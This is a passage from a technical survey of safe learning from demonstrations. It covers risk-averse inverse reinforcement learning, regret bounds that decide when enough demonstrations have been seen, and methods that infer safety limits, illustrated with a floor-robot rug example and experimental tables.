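| 0 | 0.20 |
| −40 | 0.05 |
| −500 | 0.05 |

The average is +5, so a robot that ignores risk should cross the grey areas. With a high λ, the robot drove straight through them. At λ = 0.45 it partly avoided them, and at low values it took a longer path that avoided them almost entirely. Training at λ = 0, the most cautious setting, was unstable and produced a policy with a lower average return and a lower CVaR than the one at λ = 0.2.

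In the second task, a cart balances a pole on a track. The left side of the track has the higher average reward, but under some possible rewards the cart loses reward by going there. As λ fell, the policy became safer in the worst cases, but its average return also fell. In the third task, a robot arm reaches for a goal near a region that has an 80% chance of giving a bonus and a 10% chance of giving a penalty of the same size. The arm entered this region less often as λ fell.

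These tests confirm that λ controls caution as intended. They can't show whether CVaR is better than worst-case planning, because the tail in each task was too small to include anything but the worst reward. In the navigation task, for example, α was 0.96, so the tail covered 4% of the probability. The penalty of 500 had a 5% probability and filled the whole tail, so CVaR equaled the worst-case return.

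### PG-BROIL with ranked demonstrations

The more informative experiments started from a few pairs of demonstrations and a ranking of which was better in each pair. PG-BROIL and Bayesian REX both inferred a reward posterior from the rankings. Bayesian REX then trained a policy on the average reward, while PG-BROIL also took the worst cases into account.

The researchers included four other methods. Behavioural cloning copies the better demonstrations. GAIL trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's, and RAIL is a version of GAIL that guards against bad outcomes caused by chance. Preference-based learning fits the single most likely reward. The table gives averages and standard deviations per test episode.

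| Method | Litter task: pieces collected | Litter task: steps in grey area | Arm: steps in uncertain region | Arm: steps at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 ± 1.8 | 2.7 ± 6.2 | 11.3 ± 27.4 | 39.9 ± 62.3 |
| GAIL | 2.2 ± 1.5 | 3.7 ± 9.9 | 2.3 ± 1.7 | 5.1 ± 13.0 |
| RAIL | 1.1 ± 1.2 | 2.2 ± 6.9 | 2.1 ± 1.2 | 4.6 ± 27.0 |
| Single most likely reward | 2.6 ± 1.5 | 1.2 ± 2.7 | 28.4 ± 37.7 | 16.8 ± 30.4 |
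| Average reward (Bayesian REX) | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 1.2 ± 1.7 | 13.5 ± 35.0 | 94.5 ± 70.1 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 ± 0.5 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 1.7 ± 7.2 | 102.0 ± 60.5 |

In the litter task, called TrashBot, a simulated robot should pick up trash in a white area and stay out of the grey area around it. One author steered the robot to record three pairs of demonstrations. The possible rewards were weighted sums of three features: being in the grey area, being in the white area and picking up a piece of trash. The robot tended to spend more time in the white area in the better demonstrations, so it could easily infer that being there was the goal.

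The average reward gave about equal weight to trash and the white area. The robot trained on it roamed the white area, collected little trash and sometimes slid into the grey area because it was moving too fast. But many of the rewards sampled from the posterior gave the white area a negative weight, so staying there was not safe. PG-BROIL's robot collected trash instead, about five times as much as the average-reward robot.

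The difference may be due partly to PG-BROIL's objective being easier to train on, and not only to caution. The trash lies in the white area, so a robot could presumably collect it and still earn the reward for being in that area. If so, the best policy for the average reward would also collect plenty of trash, and the robot trained on the average reward failed to find that policy. Javed and colleagues suspect that something similar happened to the robot trained on the single most likely reward.

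The safety result is also less certain than the table suggests. In an appendix result for PG-BROIL, also after 200,000 steps of practice, the robot collected 9.2 pieces of trash but spent 2.0 steps in the grey area, which is 20 times the main figure and more than the average-reward robot's 1.2. The main figures deserve more weight because they come from ten training runs with 100 test episodes each, while the appendix figures come from 100 test episodes in total. Still, the appendix result shows that a PG-BROIL robot can enter the forbidden area fairly often.

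The main result also uses the best λ the researchers tried. An engineer who didn't know the true reward might pick a worse value, so 8.4 pieces is closer to what PG-BROIL can achieve than to what a user should expect. The researchers also found that λ had little or no effect unless α was above 0.8.

The arm experiment tests whether caution helps when conditions change. In the demonstrations, the uncertain region was never close to the target, and the arm never entered the region. The five ranked pairs therefore contained no information about the region, and its sampled weights ranged from −1 to +1. The target had a strongly positive weight in every sample. In the tests, the region sometimes lay between the arm and the target.

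The average weight for the region happened to be positive, so the average-reward robot often went through it. PG-BROIL's robot cut the time in the region from 13.5 steps to 1.7 and spent about as long at the target. With no information either way, the average could have been negative, which would have given the average-reward robot a reason to avoid the region too. A cautious robot's behavior depends less on whether the average happens to be positive or negative.

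However, the number of steps in the region is a fair measure only if entering it is bad. If the region had given a bonus, PG-BROIL's robot would have missed most of it. A low count also doesn't make a policy good, since GAIL and RAIL kept the arm out of the region almost as well as PG-BROIL but rarely got it to the target.

The standard deviation of 35.0 for the average-reward robot suggests that most of its steps in the region came from a minority of episodes. All the arm results come from only three training runs, so one unusual run could change the averages considerably.

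The third task was the Atari game Boxing, with three ranked pairs and three features: hitting the opponent, getting hit and staying away. The average reward weighted landing hits heavily, so the agent trained on it stayed close to the opponent and got hit often. PG-BROIL's agent tried to land hits while avoiding the opponent's. It scored 23.9 on average (hits landed minus hits taken), while the other five methods averaged between −15.0 and 1.7. The gap is large even given PG-BROIL's standard deviation of 13.5, but the result again comes from three training runs and the best λ tried.

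The arm and Boxing experiments avoided the difficulties of human teaching because partly trained computer agents supplied the demonstrations and the researchers ranked them by the true reward or the game score. A person who ranked demonstrations inconsistently would give the robot a less accurate posterior. The features also fit the tasks closely. In Boxing, getting hit was one of only three things the reward could depend on, so nobody had to discover that it mattered.

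### Caution or a better posterior

The gridworld comparison by Bajgar and colleagues avoids two of these problems. It scored policies by a true reward hidden from every method, and it used 100 random tasks instead of a few chosen to make the demonstrations ambiguous. With ValueWalk's accurate posterior, caution barely changed the return under the true reward.

Caution made a much larger difference with the posterior from AVRIL, the fast method that was far too confident. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 100, AVRIL's policies scored −22.2 when they maximised average return and 36.7 when they maximised CVaR. Their average return in the worst 10% of cases, measured under ValueWalk's posterior, rose from −86.3 to 14.0.

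But caution does not always make up for a flawed posterior. With QVIRL's posterior, caution lowered the return under the true reward. Even AVRIL's cautious policies scored less than half as much as ValueWalk's policies without caution. In these gridworlds, a robot with a poor posterior would have gained more from better inference on the same demonstrations than from caution.

The random tasks may also understate the benefit of caution. Their rewards followed a bell curve, so extreme penalties were rare, whereas the navigation task had a 5% chance of losing 500 per step. Caution should help most when one mistake is far worse than a detour, as with a valuable rug.

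### How many demonstrations caution can replace

The BROIL and PG-BROIL experiments compared methods on a fixed set of demonstrations and did not repeat the comparison with larger sets, so they don't show how many extra demonstrations would achieve the same improvement as caution. Brown's dissertation develops separate methods for choosing a robust policy from fixed demonstrations and for getting more from the demonstrator.

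Bajgar and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations in two other simulations. QVIRL reached roughly the expert's level with fewer demonstrations than the methods that learn without a full posterior. Those methods caught up by 15 demonstrations in Lunar Lander and by 3 in a highway driving task. But these experiments compared ways of learning from demonstrations, not cautious and ordinary planning with the same posterior.

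In the floor robot example, caution has the same effect on the robot's route as seven more demonstrations. After two detours in the original room, a cautious robot with λ below 0.78 takes the detour in the new room, where it reduces its reward by 16. A robot that plans with the average reward crosses the rug. More detours in the original room would slowly raise the probability that the penalty is 20, and the average-reward robot would switch to the detour after seeing nine in total.

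A single demonstration in the room where the tiled route costs 10 could have the same effect. If the owner took the tiles there, the probability that the penalty is 20 would rise to 0.96, and the average-reward robot would take the detour in the new room. If the owner crossed the rug instead, the penalty would almost certainly be 5 or less. The robot could then cross the rug in the new room and save at least 9 each time, while a cautious robot with only the original two demonstrations would keep taking the detour.

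## Testing whether the demonstrations in hand are enough

A robot can use its reward posterior to test whether it has seen enough demonstrations. It has enough when

P(regret ≤ ε | demonstrations) ≥ α

where ε is the largest regret the user will accept and α is the confidence the user requires, usually 0.95. The robot doesn't know the true reward, but it can calculate its regret under each reward that is still plausible and check whether nearly all of those values are small.

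Brown and Niekum developed the calculation in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Trinh, Chen and Brown turned it into a rule for when to stop asking for demonstrations.

### Bounding regret from reward samples

The test has five steps:

1. Draw reward functions from the posterior.
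2. For each one, calculate the return of the best possible policy and the return of the robot's policy. The difference is the robot's regret under that reward.
3. Sort the regrets from lowest to highest.
4. Pick a value far enough up the list that it is very probably at or above the true 95% quantile of regret.
5. If that value is no more than ε, stop. Otherwise, ask for another demonstration and repeat.

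Step 2 is slow because the robot has to solve a planning problem for every sampled reward. The step also needs a fixed reward scale, so Brown and Niekum make the absolute values of the weights add up to 1.

The robot's policy can come from any source, including an engineer who wrote it by hand. In a driving simulation, Brown and Niekum gave the robot one demonstration of 100 actions, in which the car avoided collisions and stayed on the road. They then calculated regret bounds for three ready-made policies and, for comparison, a worst-case bound, which assumes whichever reward makes the policy look worst, however implausible that reward is.

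| Policy | Collisions | 95% regret bound | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars and prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road but ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road and tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The 95% bound ranks the policies correctly. The worst-case bound ranks the safe driver last, because that driver's choice of lane differs most from the demonstration and a collision takes up much less time than driving in a lane.

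### How many reward samples the test needs

Each independent sample has a 95% chance of falling below the true 95% quantile. The largest of n samples is too low only if all n of them fall below it, which has a probability of 0.95ⁿ. The largest sample is therefore a valid upper bound with probability

1 − 0.95ⁿ

The confidence is 0.949 for 58 samples and 0.952 for 59, so 59 is the smallest number that gives at least 95%. A bound on the 99% quantile would need 299 samples.

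The 95% quantile accounts for uncertainty about what the owner wants, while the 95% confidence level accounts for the limited number of samples. Drawing more samples makes the estimate of the quantile more precise but adds no information about what the owner wants.

With more than the minimum, the robot no longer has to use the largest value. It can use the jth value in the sorted list, where j is the smallest number for which

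Σ C(n, i) × 0.95ⁱ × 0.05ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≥ 0.95, summing from i = 0 to j − 1

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples from n. With 495 samples, for example, j is 479, so the robot can ignore the 16 largest regrets.

Brown and Niekum's algorithm replaces this sum with a bell-curve approximation, which makes little difference when there are many samples. With 495, it picks the 478th value, for a confidence of about 94%. With few samples, it is too lenient. It would accept the largest of 28 samples, which gives a confidence of only 76%.

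All these figures assume independent samples, but consecutive MCMC samples are correlated. If each reward appeared about twice in a row, 59 samples would contain only about 30 independent ones, and the confidence would fall to 79%. Brown and Niekum ran their sampler for 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every 20th sample after that. This reduces the correlation but doesn't guarantee independence. The posterior also has to be roughly right. When demonstrators acted at random 20% of the time and the researchers set the rationality parameter to 50, the bound was often below the true regret.

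### Why older bounds asked for a million demonstrations

Earlier guarantees for IRL used only the demonstrator's average feature totals. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng proved that a robot could come within ε of the demonstrator's return, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if the number of demonstrations m satisfied

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k / δ)

where k is the number of features and γ is the discount factor. With four features, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 1,624,056 demonstrations. Even for ε = 0.5 it gives 64,963.

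Trinh and colleagues compared these numbers with their own results. In a gridworld with 25 squares and four features, their regret bounds approached zero after five or six demonstrations, each a single action in a single square. The older formula counts complete recordings, so the difference in the amount of data is even larger than the difference in counts. However, the older guarantee holds for every possible set of weights and doesn't need a model of human error, while the newer bound depends on a prior and the Boltzmann rule. The thresholds also have different units, because the older formula uses raw reward and Trinh and colleagues rescaled theirs.

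Brown and Niekum applied both kinds of bound to the same policies in 200 random gridworlds. After one demonstration, their bound averaged 0.94, while an older bound by Syed and Schapire was 142.59. After nine, the figures were 0.13 and 47.53. No policy could lose more than 10 in these worlds, so the older bound gave no useful information. It would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. Brown and Niekum's bound was at or above the true regret in about 98% of cases.

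The newer bound needs less data because it uses the demonstrator's individual choices and the layout of the environment. Brown and Niekum's *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2017) gives a small example with three demonstrations from different starting squares. After two demonstrations, the newer bound on regret was below 0.0074, because the robot could infer the third path from what it had learned. The worst-case bound stayed high until the robot had seen a demonstration from every starting square.

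### Stopping rules in simulation

Trinh and colleagues measured normalised regret:

(best return − robot's return) / (best return − return of a random policy)

A score of 0 means the robot does as well as possible, and 1 means it does no better than choosing actions at random. A user can set a threshold such as 0.3 without knowing the units of the reward.

They tested thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 in four simulated tasks: a gridworld, highway driving, Lunar Lander, and Lavaworld, in which a robot has to reach a goal smoothly without touching lava. The simulated demonstrators made no mistakes. The researchers compared the regret bound with two simpler stopping rules that they adapted from other areas of machine learning:

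- **Convergence:** stop when the robot's policy has stayed the same for a set number of demonstrations.
- **Validation set:** hold back some demonstrations and stop when the policy reproduces every action in them.

Each rule's F1 score is 1 if the robot always stops exactly when its true regret is low enough, and falls if the robot stops too early or keeps asking for demonstrations it doesn't need. In the gridworld and driving tasks, the regret bound scored close to 1 at every threshold and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the validation set. Convergence needed slightly fewer than the regret bound, but its F1 scores were much lower. In Lunar Lander and Lavaworld, the regret bound needed far fewer demonstrations than either alternative, and its F1 scores did not differ significantly from those of the validation set.

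The F1 score weights both kinds of error equally, but the rate of early stopping matters more for safety, because stopping too early can leave an unsafe robot in use, while asking for an unnecessary demonstration only wastes time. In a separate test with imperfect demonstrations, this rate stayed below 5% until about 20% of the demonstrations were wrong, and overall accuracy stayed above 95% until about 30% were wrong. The number of demonstrations the robot requested hardly changed as the share of wrong demonstrations rose.

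When the researchers supplied repeated or ambiguous demonstrations, the robot asked for more. The simpler rules can fail with such demonstrations. If the floor robot watched detour after detour in the original room, its best guess for the penalty would stay at 20 and its policy would match every held-back detour. Under both rules, it would soon stop asking for demonstrations, although a penalty of 5 would still be almost as likely as 20.

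Letting the robot choose the state for its next demonstration reduced the share of states from which it needed demonstrations by about 13% in the gridworld and driving tasks, with no loss of accuracy. The robot chose the state with the highest regret bound. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that the regret from that state may come from a bad choice later on the path, where a demonstration would be more useful.

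That paper's own method chooses questions by how much they should reveal about the robot's mistakes. In gridworlds with 100 squares and two possible starting squares, it took about 50 single-action demonstrations to reach a regret of at most 0.1 with 90% probability. The paper also proves an upper limit on the expected number of demonstrations, the first such result for imperfect demonstrators. But the limit is very loose. It is about 1.5 trillion demonstrations for a gridworld of this size with four actions, assuming a discount factor of 0.9.

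### A study with 11 people

Trinh and colleagues also recruited 11 people on a university campus to teach simulated robots through a web page. Each person taught a gridworld robot and a driving robot under all three stopping rules, without knowing which rule was in use. The threshold for normalised regret was 0.3. Once a rule ended the teaching, the person rated the robot's policy from 1 to 5.

| Task | Stopping rule | States demonstrated | Average rating |
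|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | Regret bound | 22% | 4.31 |
| Gridworld | Convergence | 45% | 3.47 |
| Gridworld | Validation set | 64% | 4.00 |
| Driving | Regret bound | 25% | 4.15 |
| Driving | Convergence | 69% | 3.00 |
| Driving | Validation set | 60% | 4.00 |

The regret bound let the robot learn from far fewer demonstrations without a clear drop in ratings. The reduction was statistically significant in both tasks. The differences in ratings weren't significant, so the study doesn't show that people preferred the policies learned with the bound.

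At the same threshold, people needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated demonstrators, which chose states at random. People needed fewer even though they made mistakes in 14% of their gridworld demonstrations and 8% of their driving ones. The researchers think people picked more informative examples.

The study was an easier test than a real home would be. In the gridworld, participants taught the robot a reward function they had been given. In the driving task, they wrote down their own weights for the lanes, collisions and dirt before demonstrating. The robot therefore had the right list of features, and the participants had already put their preferences into numbers. An owner who has never thought about how much the rug matters might give less consistent demonstrations.

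### When the safe route fails the test

In the floor robot's original room, two demonstrated detours are enough. The penalty is then 5 or 20 with probability about 0.957, and the detour is the best route in either case, so the 95% bound on its regret is 0.

The same two demonstrations are not enough for the new room, where the tiled detour costs 16. With only four possible penalties, the robot can calculate the bounds exactly:

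| Measure | Crossing the rug | Taking the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 95% bound on regret | 6 | 9 |
| 95% bound on cost | 22 | 16 |

A safe policy can fail a regret test because it is wasteful. The detour never loses more than 16, but it has the higher regret bound because crossing the rug would have been better by 9 for an owner with a penalty of 5. If the threshold is 7, the test rejects the detour and accepts crossing, even though crossing has about an even chance of losing 22.

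A failed test does show that more information could be valuable. One demonstration in the room where the tiled route costs 10 would lower the regret bound to 0 for whichever route matched the owner's choice there. If the robot saw only more detours in the original room, the bound for the detour would stay at 9 until it had seen 61 of them.

Sampling would make the test stricter in this case. The penalty has a 4.3% chance of being 0 or 1, which would make the detour's regret 14 or 13. With 59 samples, the chance that at least one has such a penalty, raising the largest regret above 9, is about 93%.

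Normalising the regret hides how much is at stake. A robot that chose its route at random would take the wrong one half the time, so it would have half the regret of a robot that always took the wrong one. A wrong choice therefore always has a normalised regret of 2, whether the rug penalty is 20 or 2,000. The effect is less extreme in tasks with many steps, but a serious mistake can still look small if random behaviour would have been far worse.

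### Regret, absolute cost or improvement

A regret test is suitable when wasted effort matters as well as damage, or when no policy is already known to be safe. It also ignores penalties that no policy can avoid. If every route across a room carried a penalty of at least 16, the robot could still pass the test by choosing the best one.

An absolute loss test works if the owner can name a loss they won't accept. With a limit of 20, the detour in the new room would pass without any demonstrations, and crossing would fail after two. But this test requires a reward with meaningful units and a fixed zero point, which demonstrations alone can't provide. Absolute return can also favour unfamiliar behaviour, as it did when Brown and colleagues' fully cautious robot took a shortcut through a red square. If the owner's limit is a rule rather than an amount of loss, *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained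 Reinforcement Learning* (2024) offers a similar yes-or-no test for inferred constraints.

When a safe policy already exists, the robot can test whether a new one would be better. Trinh and colleagues calculate the improvement as

(robot's return − baseline's return) / baseline's return

and require a high-confidence lower bound on it to exceed a chosen percentage. The F1 scores for this test were between 0.95 and 1.00 for required improvements of 20% to 60%. They fell slightly as the requirement rose in the gridworld and driving tasks, mainly because the robot underestimated good policies and kept asking.

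The formula works only if the baseline return is positive. If the return is negative, as in the rug example, dividing by it makes improvements look like losses, so an engineer should divide by its absolute value. With the detour as the baseline in the new room, crossing is 56% better if the penalty is 5 and 37.5% worse if it is 20. The lower bound is −37.5%, so the robot keeps to the tiles until it learns more. An owner worried about the rug would want this, provided the baseline is safe.

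### Whether caution lets the robot stop sooner

The definition of demonstration sufficiency applies to any policy, but Trinh and colleagues tested only the best policy for the most probable reward. Their results therefore don't show how many demonstrations a cautious policy would save.

Brown and Niekum had already shown that a robot can lower its regret bound without new data. In a small gridworld with white and red squares, the robot saw one demonstration, which suggested that red was worse but not by how much. The algorithm started from the best-guess policy and repeatedly changed the action in one square, each time choosing the change that lowered the 99% regret bound most. The final policy avoided red completely, unlike the best-guess policy. They did not count how many demonstrations the best-guess policy would have needed to reach the same bound.

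Two later studies leave the same gap. The 2025 paper on choosing demonstrations used a policy that picks the action most likely to be best in each state, and did not test a cautious one. Bajgar and colleagues compared cautious and average-reward policies, but only with five short demonstrations per gridworld. To measure the saving in demonstrations, researchers could run the same stopping test with a best-guess policy and with one chosen to minimise the regret bound, then count how many each needs.

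In the new room, choosing randomly between routes can reduce the number of demonstrations needed. With a threshold of 5, both routes fail after two demonstrated detours. But a robot that crosses the rug 60% of the time and otherwise takes the detour has an average regret of 3.6 whether the penalty is 5 or 20. Its 95% bound is also 3.6, so it passes with no further demonstrations. This works only because regret averages over the robot's random choices. If the penalty is 20, the robot still crosses the rug on 60% of its trips, and each crossing reduces its reward by 22.

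## Inferring safety limits from safe demonstrations

A robot that crosses the rug on 60% of its trips can pass a regret test, but it would be unacceptable to an owner who wants it to stay off the rug entirely. Staying off the rug is then a limit, meaning a condition the robot has to meet however much reward it could gain by breaking it. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) infers such limits from demonstrations. It usually assumes that the robot already knows what the task rewards, such as saving time and energy, and has to infer only what the demonstrator refuses to do.

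### Limits and penalties

Researchers usually write a limit as a bound on a separate measure of violations:

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total violations] ≤ d

If d is 0, every run has to respect the limit, so the limit is hard. If d is above 0, the limit is soft, and some runs may exceed it as long as the average does not. For example, a limit of 0.1 rug crossings per trip allows one crossing every ten trips on average.

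A limit and a penalty can explain the same demonstrations but lead to different behaviour elsewhere. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an expert who could earn 10 by taking the shortest path through a certain spot but always takes a longer path that earns 9. This choice could be explained by a ban on entering that spot or by a penalty of 1.5, which lowers the value of the shortest path to 8.5. If the longer path earns only 8 in a new environment, a robot that learned the penalty takes the shortest path, while a robot that learned the ban still avoids the spot.

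A floor robot with a rug penalty of 20 will cross the rug whenever the tiled route has a total penalty above 22. That suits an owner who would make the same trade, but not one who wants no crossings at all. A hard limit would rule out crossings, but the robot then couldn't do its task if the only way across a room is over the rug.

Solvers often enforce a limit by adding a penalty and adjusting its size until the policy stays within the bound. They can recalculate that penalty for each new environment, whereas a penalty learned by ordinary IRL stays at the size that suited the original environment. Learning a single combined reward makes training more stable, according to Liu and colleagues, but the result transfers less reliably.

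Engineers can also reuse limits across tasks. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) keeps the limits separate from the planner and uses a small model to select the ones that apply to the current task and scene. A fixed list can't cover every situation, so the system adds new limits as it discovers them.

### Why safe demonstrations don't show where the limit is

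A driver who never follows another car at less than 25 metres might have a limit of 25 metres, 20 or 5. All the demonstrations are within the limit, so they can't show how much closer the driver would be willing to get. A rule that bans everything the driver didn't do would fit any set of demonstrations, but it would stop the robot from doing anything new.

Many methods therefore look for the smallest set of restrictions that explains the demonstrations. This is incautious because the set leaves out any forbidden place the demonstrator had no reason to enter, so the robot may go there.

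The best evidence of a limit is a demonstrator who gives up reward. In the original room, the detour has a penalty of 4 and the shortcut has a penalty of 2, before any penalty for the rug. If the owner never makes mistakes and, apart from the limit, cares only about time and energy, something on the shortcut must be off limits. It could be the whole rug, only its fringe or one valuable patch. Repeating the detour doesn't show which, and a detour taken out of habit would suggest a limit that doesn't exist.

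*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses this kind of evidence to create artificial unsafe examples. The method first learns from the safe demonstrations how the robot moves. It then searches near each demonstration for imagined movements that would have earned more reward. A good demonstrator would have chosen those movements if they were allowed, so the method treats them as violations and trains a neural network to recognise the limit.

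In simulations, the new method gave more accurate limits and safer behaviour than earlier methods that learn from fixed data. The main earlier method also needed recordings from policies that might break the limit. But the new method depends on near-optimal demonstrators, and its main version must be given the task reward.

### Choosing how confident to be in a limit

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* lets the user choose a confidence level, c. From a set of demonstrations, the method aims to infer a limit that is at least as strict as the true one with probability c. Earlier methods that kept a distribution over limits used its average, which could easily be too loose.

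The method estimates φ, the share of people who would judge a given movement safe. It works as follows:

1. A neural network compares the movement with every demonstration and decides how much each one counts as evidence that the movement is safe or unsafe.
2. The totals define a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion.
3. The robot uses a low estimate, φ*, chosen so that the true share is at least φ* with probability c.
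4. The robot trains a policy under the resulting limit, updates the network and repeats.

More demonstrations allow a looser limit because they narrow the distribution. If n demonstrations all count fully as evidence of safety, and none counts against it, the estimate is

φ* = (1 − c)^(1/(n + 1))

At 90% confidence, φ* is 0.63 with 4 such demonstrations and 0.89 with 19. With 4 demonstrations, lowering the confidence to 50% would raise φ* to 0.87.

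To decide when to stop collecting demonstrations, the user also sets a minimum return. The demonstrations are insufficient if the policy trained under the limit earns less than this minimum. The user can then collect more, which loosens the limit at the same confidence, or accept a lower confidence. With a regret-based test, the user collects more data when the robot might be making costly mistakes, whereas here the user does so when the limit is too strict for the robot to do its job well. If the confidence level is accurate, the strict limit provides safety from the start, and the extra demonstrations improve performance.

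The researchers tested the method on five simulated robots and two highway driving tasks, with 50 runs of each experiment. At 70% confidence, the share of runs that broke the true limit was below 30% on four of the five simulated robots. The exception was a pole-balancing task that gives ten times as much reward per step near the forbidden region as in the safest area. All the methods did poorly on this task, which matters because a limit is most useful when breaking it would earn more reward.

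In a two-legged walking task at 80% confidence, violations were below 20% with 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations, and the return rose with each increase. With 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and return. The researchers found that 70–80% confidence gave the best balance between the two.

Violations in nearly 30% of runs would still be far too many for most household limits. A policy trained under a good limit can also break it, so the confidence level does not guarantee how the policy will behave. The tested limits were also simple. Each simulated robot had one boundary on its position, and the driving tasks had a minimum distance of 20 metres or a maximum speed of 40 metres per second. The method assumes a known reward and demonstrators who make no mistakes. The simulated-robot experiments took 80 hours of computing on average.

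### Planning with every limit that fits

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, keep every limit that fits the demonstrations instead of choosing one. In the main version, the forbidden region is made of boxes whose edges are unknown. The method has four steps:

1. Find a large block of possible box edges that would make each demonstration locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve it without breaking a limit. Set that block aside and search again until no possibilities remain.
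2. Give all the remaining limits equal probability, or use a prior if one is available.
3. Plan a path that is as likely as possible to be safe, or one that balances its cost against its probability of being safe.
4. While moving, use sensor readings to rule out some of the limits, and change the plan if necessary.

Chou and colleagues' earlier method planned only paths that were safe under every possible limit. Such a path may not exist in a cluttered home. Like CVaR methods, the newer method takes unlikely possibilities into account without basing the plan on any single one.

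The table compares it with a more cautious or less informed alternative and with an optimistic planner for each task. Lower numbers are better.

| Task | Demonstrations | Measure | Chou and colleagues | Alternative | Optimistic planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with an unknown load | 1 | Limits broken | 0.54 | 1.30 (enforces as many sampled limits as it can) | 9.10 |
| Arm beside a shelf | 2 | Joint movement, in radians | 8.19 | 18.24 (no demonstrations or box model) | 143.31 |
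| Drone in a maze | 5 | Control effort | 1.28 | 6.29 (safe under every limit) | 5.51 |

With the same five demonstrations in the maze, insisting on safety under every possible limit took almost five times as much effort as planning with probabilities, so planning with probabilities made better use of the data. But in both drone experiments, the researchers drew the true limits from the set the robot already considered possible, so the robot's beliefs were correct by design.

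In the arm experiment, the arm hit an object on the lower shelf that was missing from its model. No single box could explain both the demonstrations and the collision, so the method added a second box and planned again, and the arm reached the goal.

A robot can learn a safety limit by violating it if it can sense the violation and the violation does little harm. A bump sensor can detect a shelf, but a floor robot has no sensor to detect whether its owner minds wheels on the rug.

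### SafeQIL

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, an algorithm that makes the robot cautious in situations that don't resemble the demonstrations, rather than inferring a safety limit. One network estimates the probability p that a state belongs among the demonstrated ones. In familiar states, the robot learns mainly from the task reward. In unfamiliar states, it receives a penalty of log p, and training discourages it from valuing an action more highly than the action in the most similar demonstration.

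SafeQIL can't distinguish unfamiliar states that are dangerous from those that are merely new. If the floor robot had learned on white tiles, it might avoid grey tiles as well as the rug.

The researchers recorded 40 violation-free human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks. Each algorithm then practised in simulation. The table gives the average reward followed by the average violation cost. VICRL infers a distribution over limits, and SAC-GAIL imitates the demonstrations without using the task reward.

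| Task | Ignoring limits | SafeQIL | VICRL | SAC-GAIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 27.5 / 49.2 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 7.2 / 44.8 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle within boundaries | 58.8 / 392.2 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 11.9 / 34.0 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons | 19.5 / 299.3 | −3.8 / 70.1 | −14.1 / 34.7 | 0.1 / 98.2 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object | 1.5 / 245.4 | −0.6 / 57.2 | −9.1 / 55.8 | 0.8 / 88.0 | 7.5 / 0 |

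SafeQIL reduced violations by 30% to 92% compared with an agent that ignored limits. But its average reward was negative on the button and pushing tasks, so some of the reduction came from failing to do the tasks. On the circling task, VICRL earned about the same reward as SafeQIL with a fifth of its violation cost. On the pushing task, Papadopoulos and Vouros judged that SAC-GAIL balanced reward and safety better than SafeQIL. SafeQIL's violation cost on the button task also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 73.0 across three training runs. The human demonstrator broke no limits and earned more reward than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks.

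More demonstrations often failed to help. On the pushing task, increasing the number of demonstrations from 40 to 160 raised SafeQIL's violation cost from 57.2 to 100.1 and lowered its reward. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the demonstrator's strategy drifted over several days of recording, pairing similar situations with conflicting actions. They didn't test this explanation separately. On the goal task, however, SafeQIL earned about twice as much reward with 160 demonstrations as with 40, at the same violation cost. With 320, it again did worse.

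### Risk maps from videos and a language model

*Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* combines a few videos of safe behavior with a large model's general knowledge. The researchers filmed one person moving objects around other objects in seven videos, each 30 seconds to 2 minutes long. A small network learned from these videos how close people bring one object to another. ChatGPT then rated about 60,000 pairs of household objects from 1 (unsafe together) to 5 (safe).

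For two objects at distance d, the method multiplies the two sources of information:

safety score = P(distance below d | safe, objects) × P(safe | objects)

The videos supply the first term and ChatGPT supplies the second. Bayes' rule would also divide by how often the objects come within distance d, safely or not. Calculating that requires unsafe examples, so the researchers assume it is the same for all pairs of objects and leave it out. The resulting score can rank risks but can't show how close is too close, so the researchers had to choose a cut-off of 0.1 for the robot tests.

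Seventeen people ranked recordings of a cup moving through two scenes by how safe they looked. The risk map matched their choice of the safest and riskiest recording in both scenes. The best general-purpose model, a version of ChatGPT that reasons before answering, matched their choices in 9 of 12 attempts. The comparison favoured the risk map because it used 20 frames from each recording, while the chatbots were given only two.

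In 16 robot experiments, 14 people rated the robot's movements for risk. A planner using the risk map got the top rating 134 times out of 224. Two policies trained on about 30 demonstrations got it 13 and 14 times, and a human operator got it 62 times. The raters judged only risk, so an unnecessarily wide detour may not have counted against the planner.

*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) lists similar systems that use pretrained models to guide driving with imagined futures, detect visual anomalies, or update what a robot treats as safe based on a person's comments.

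### Whether a large model replaces data

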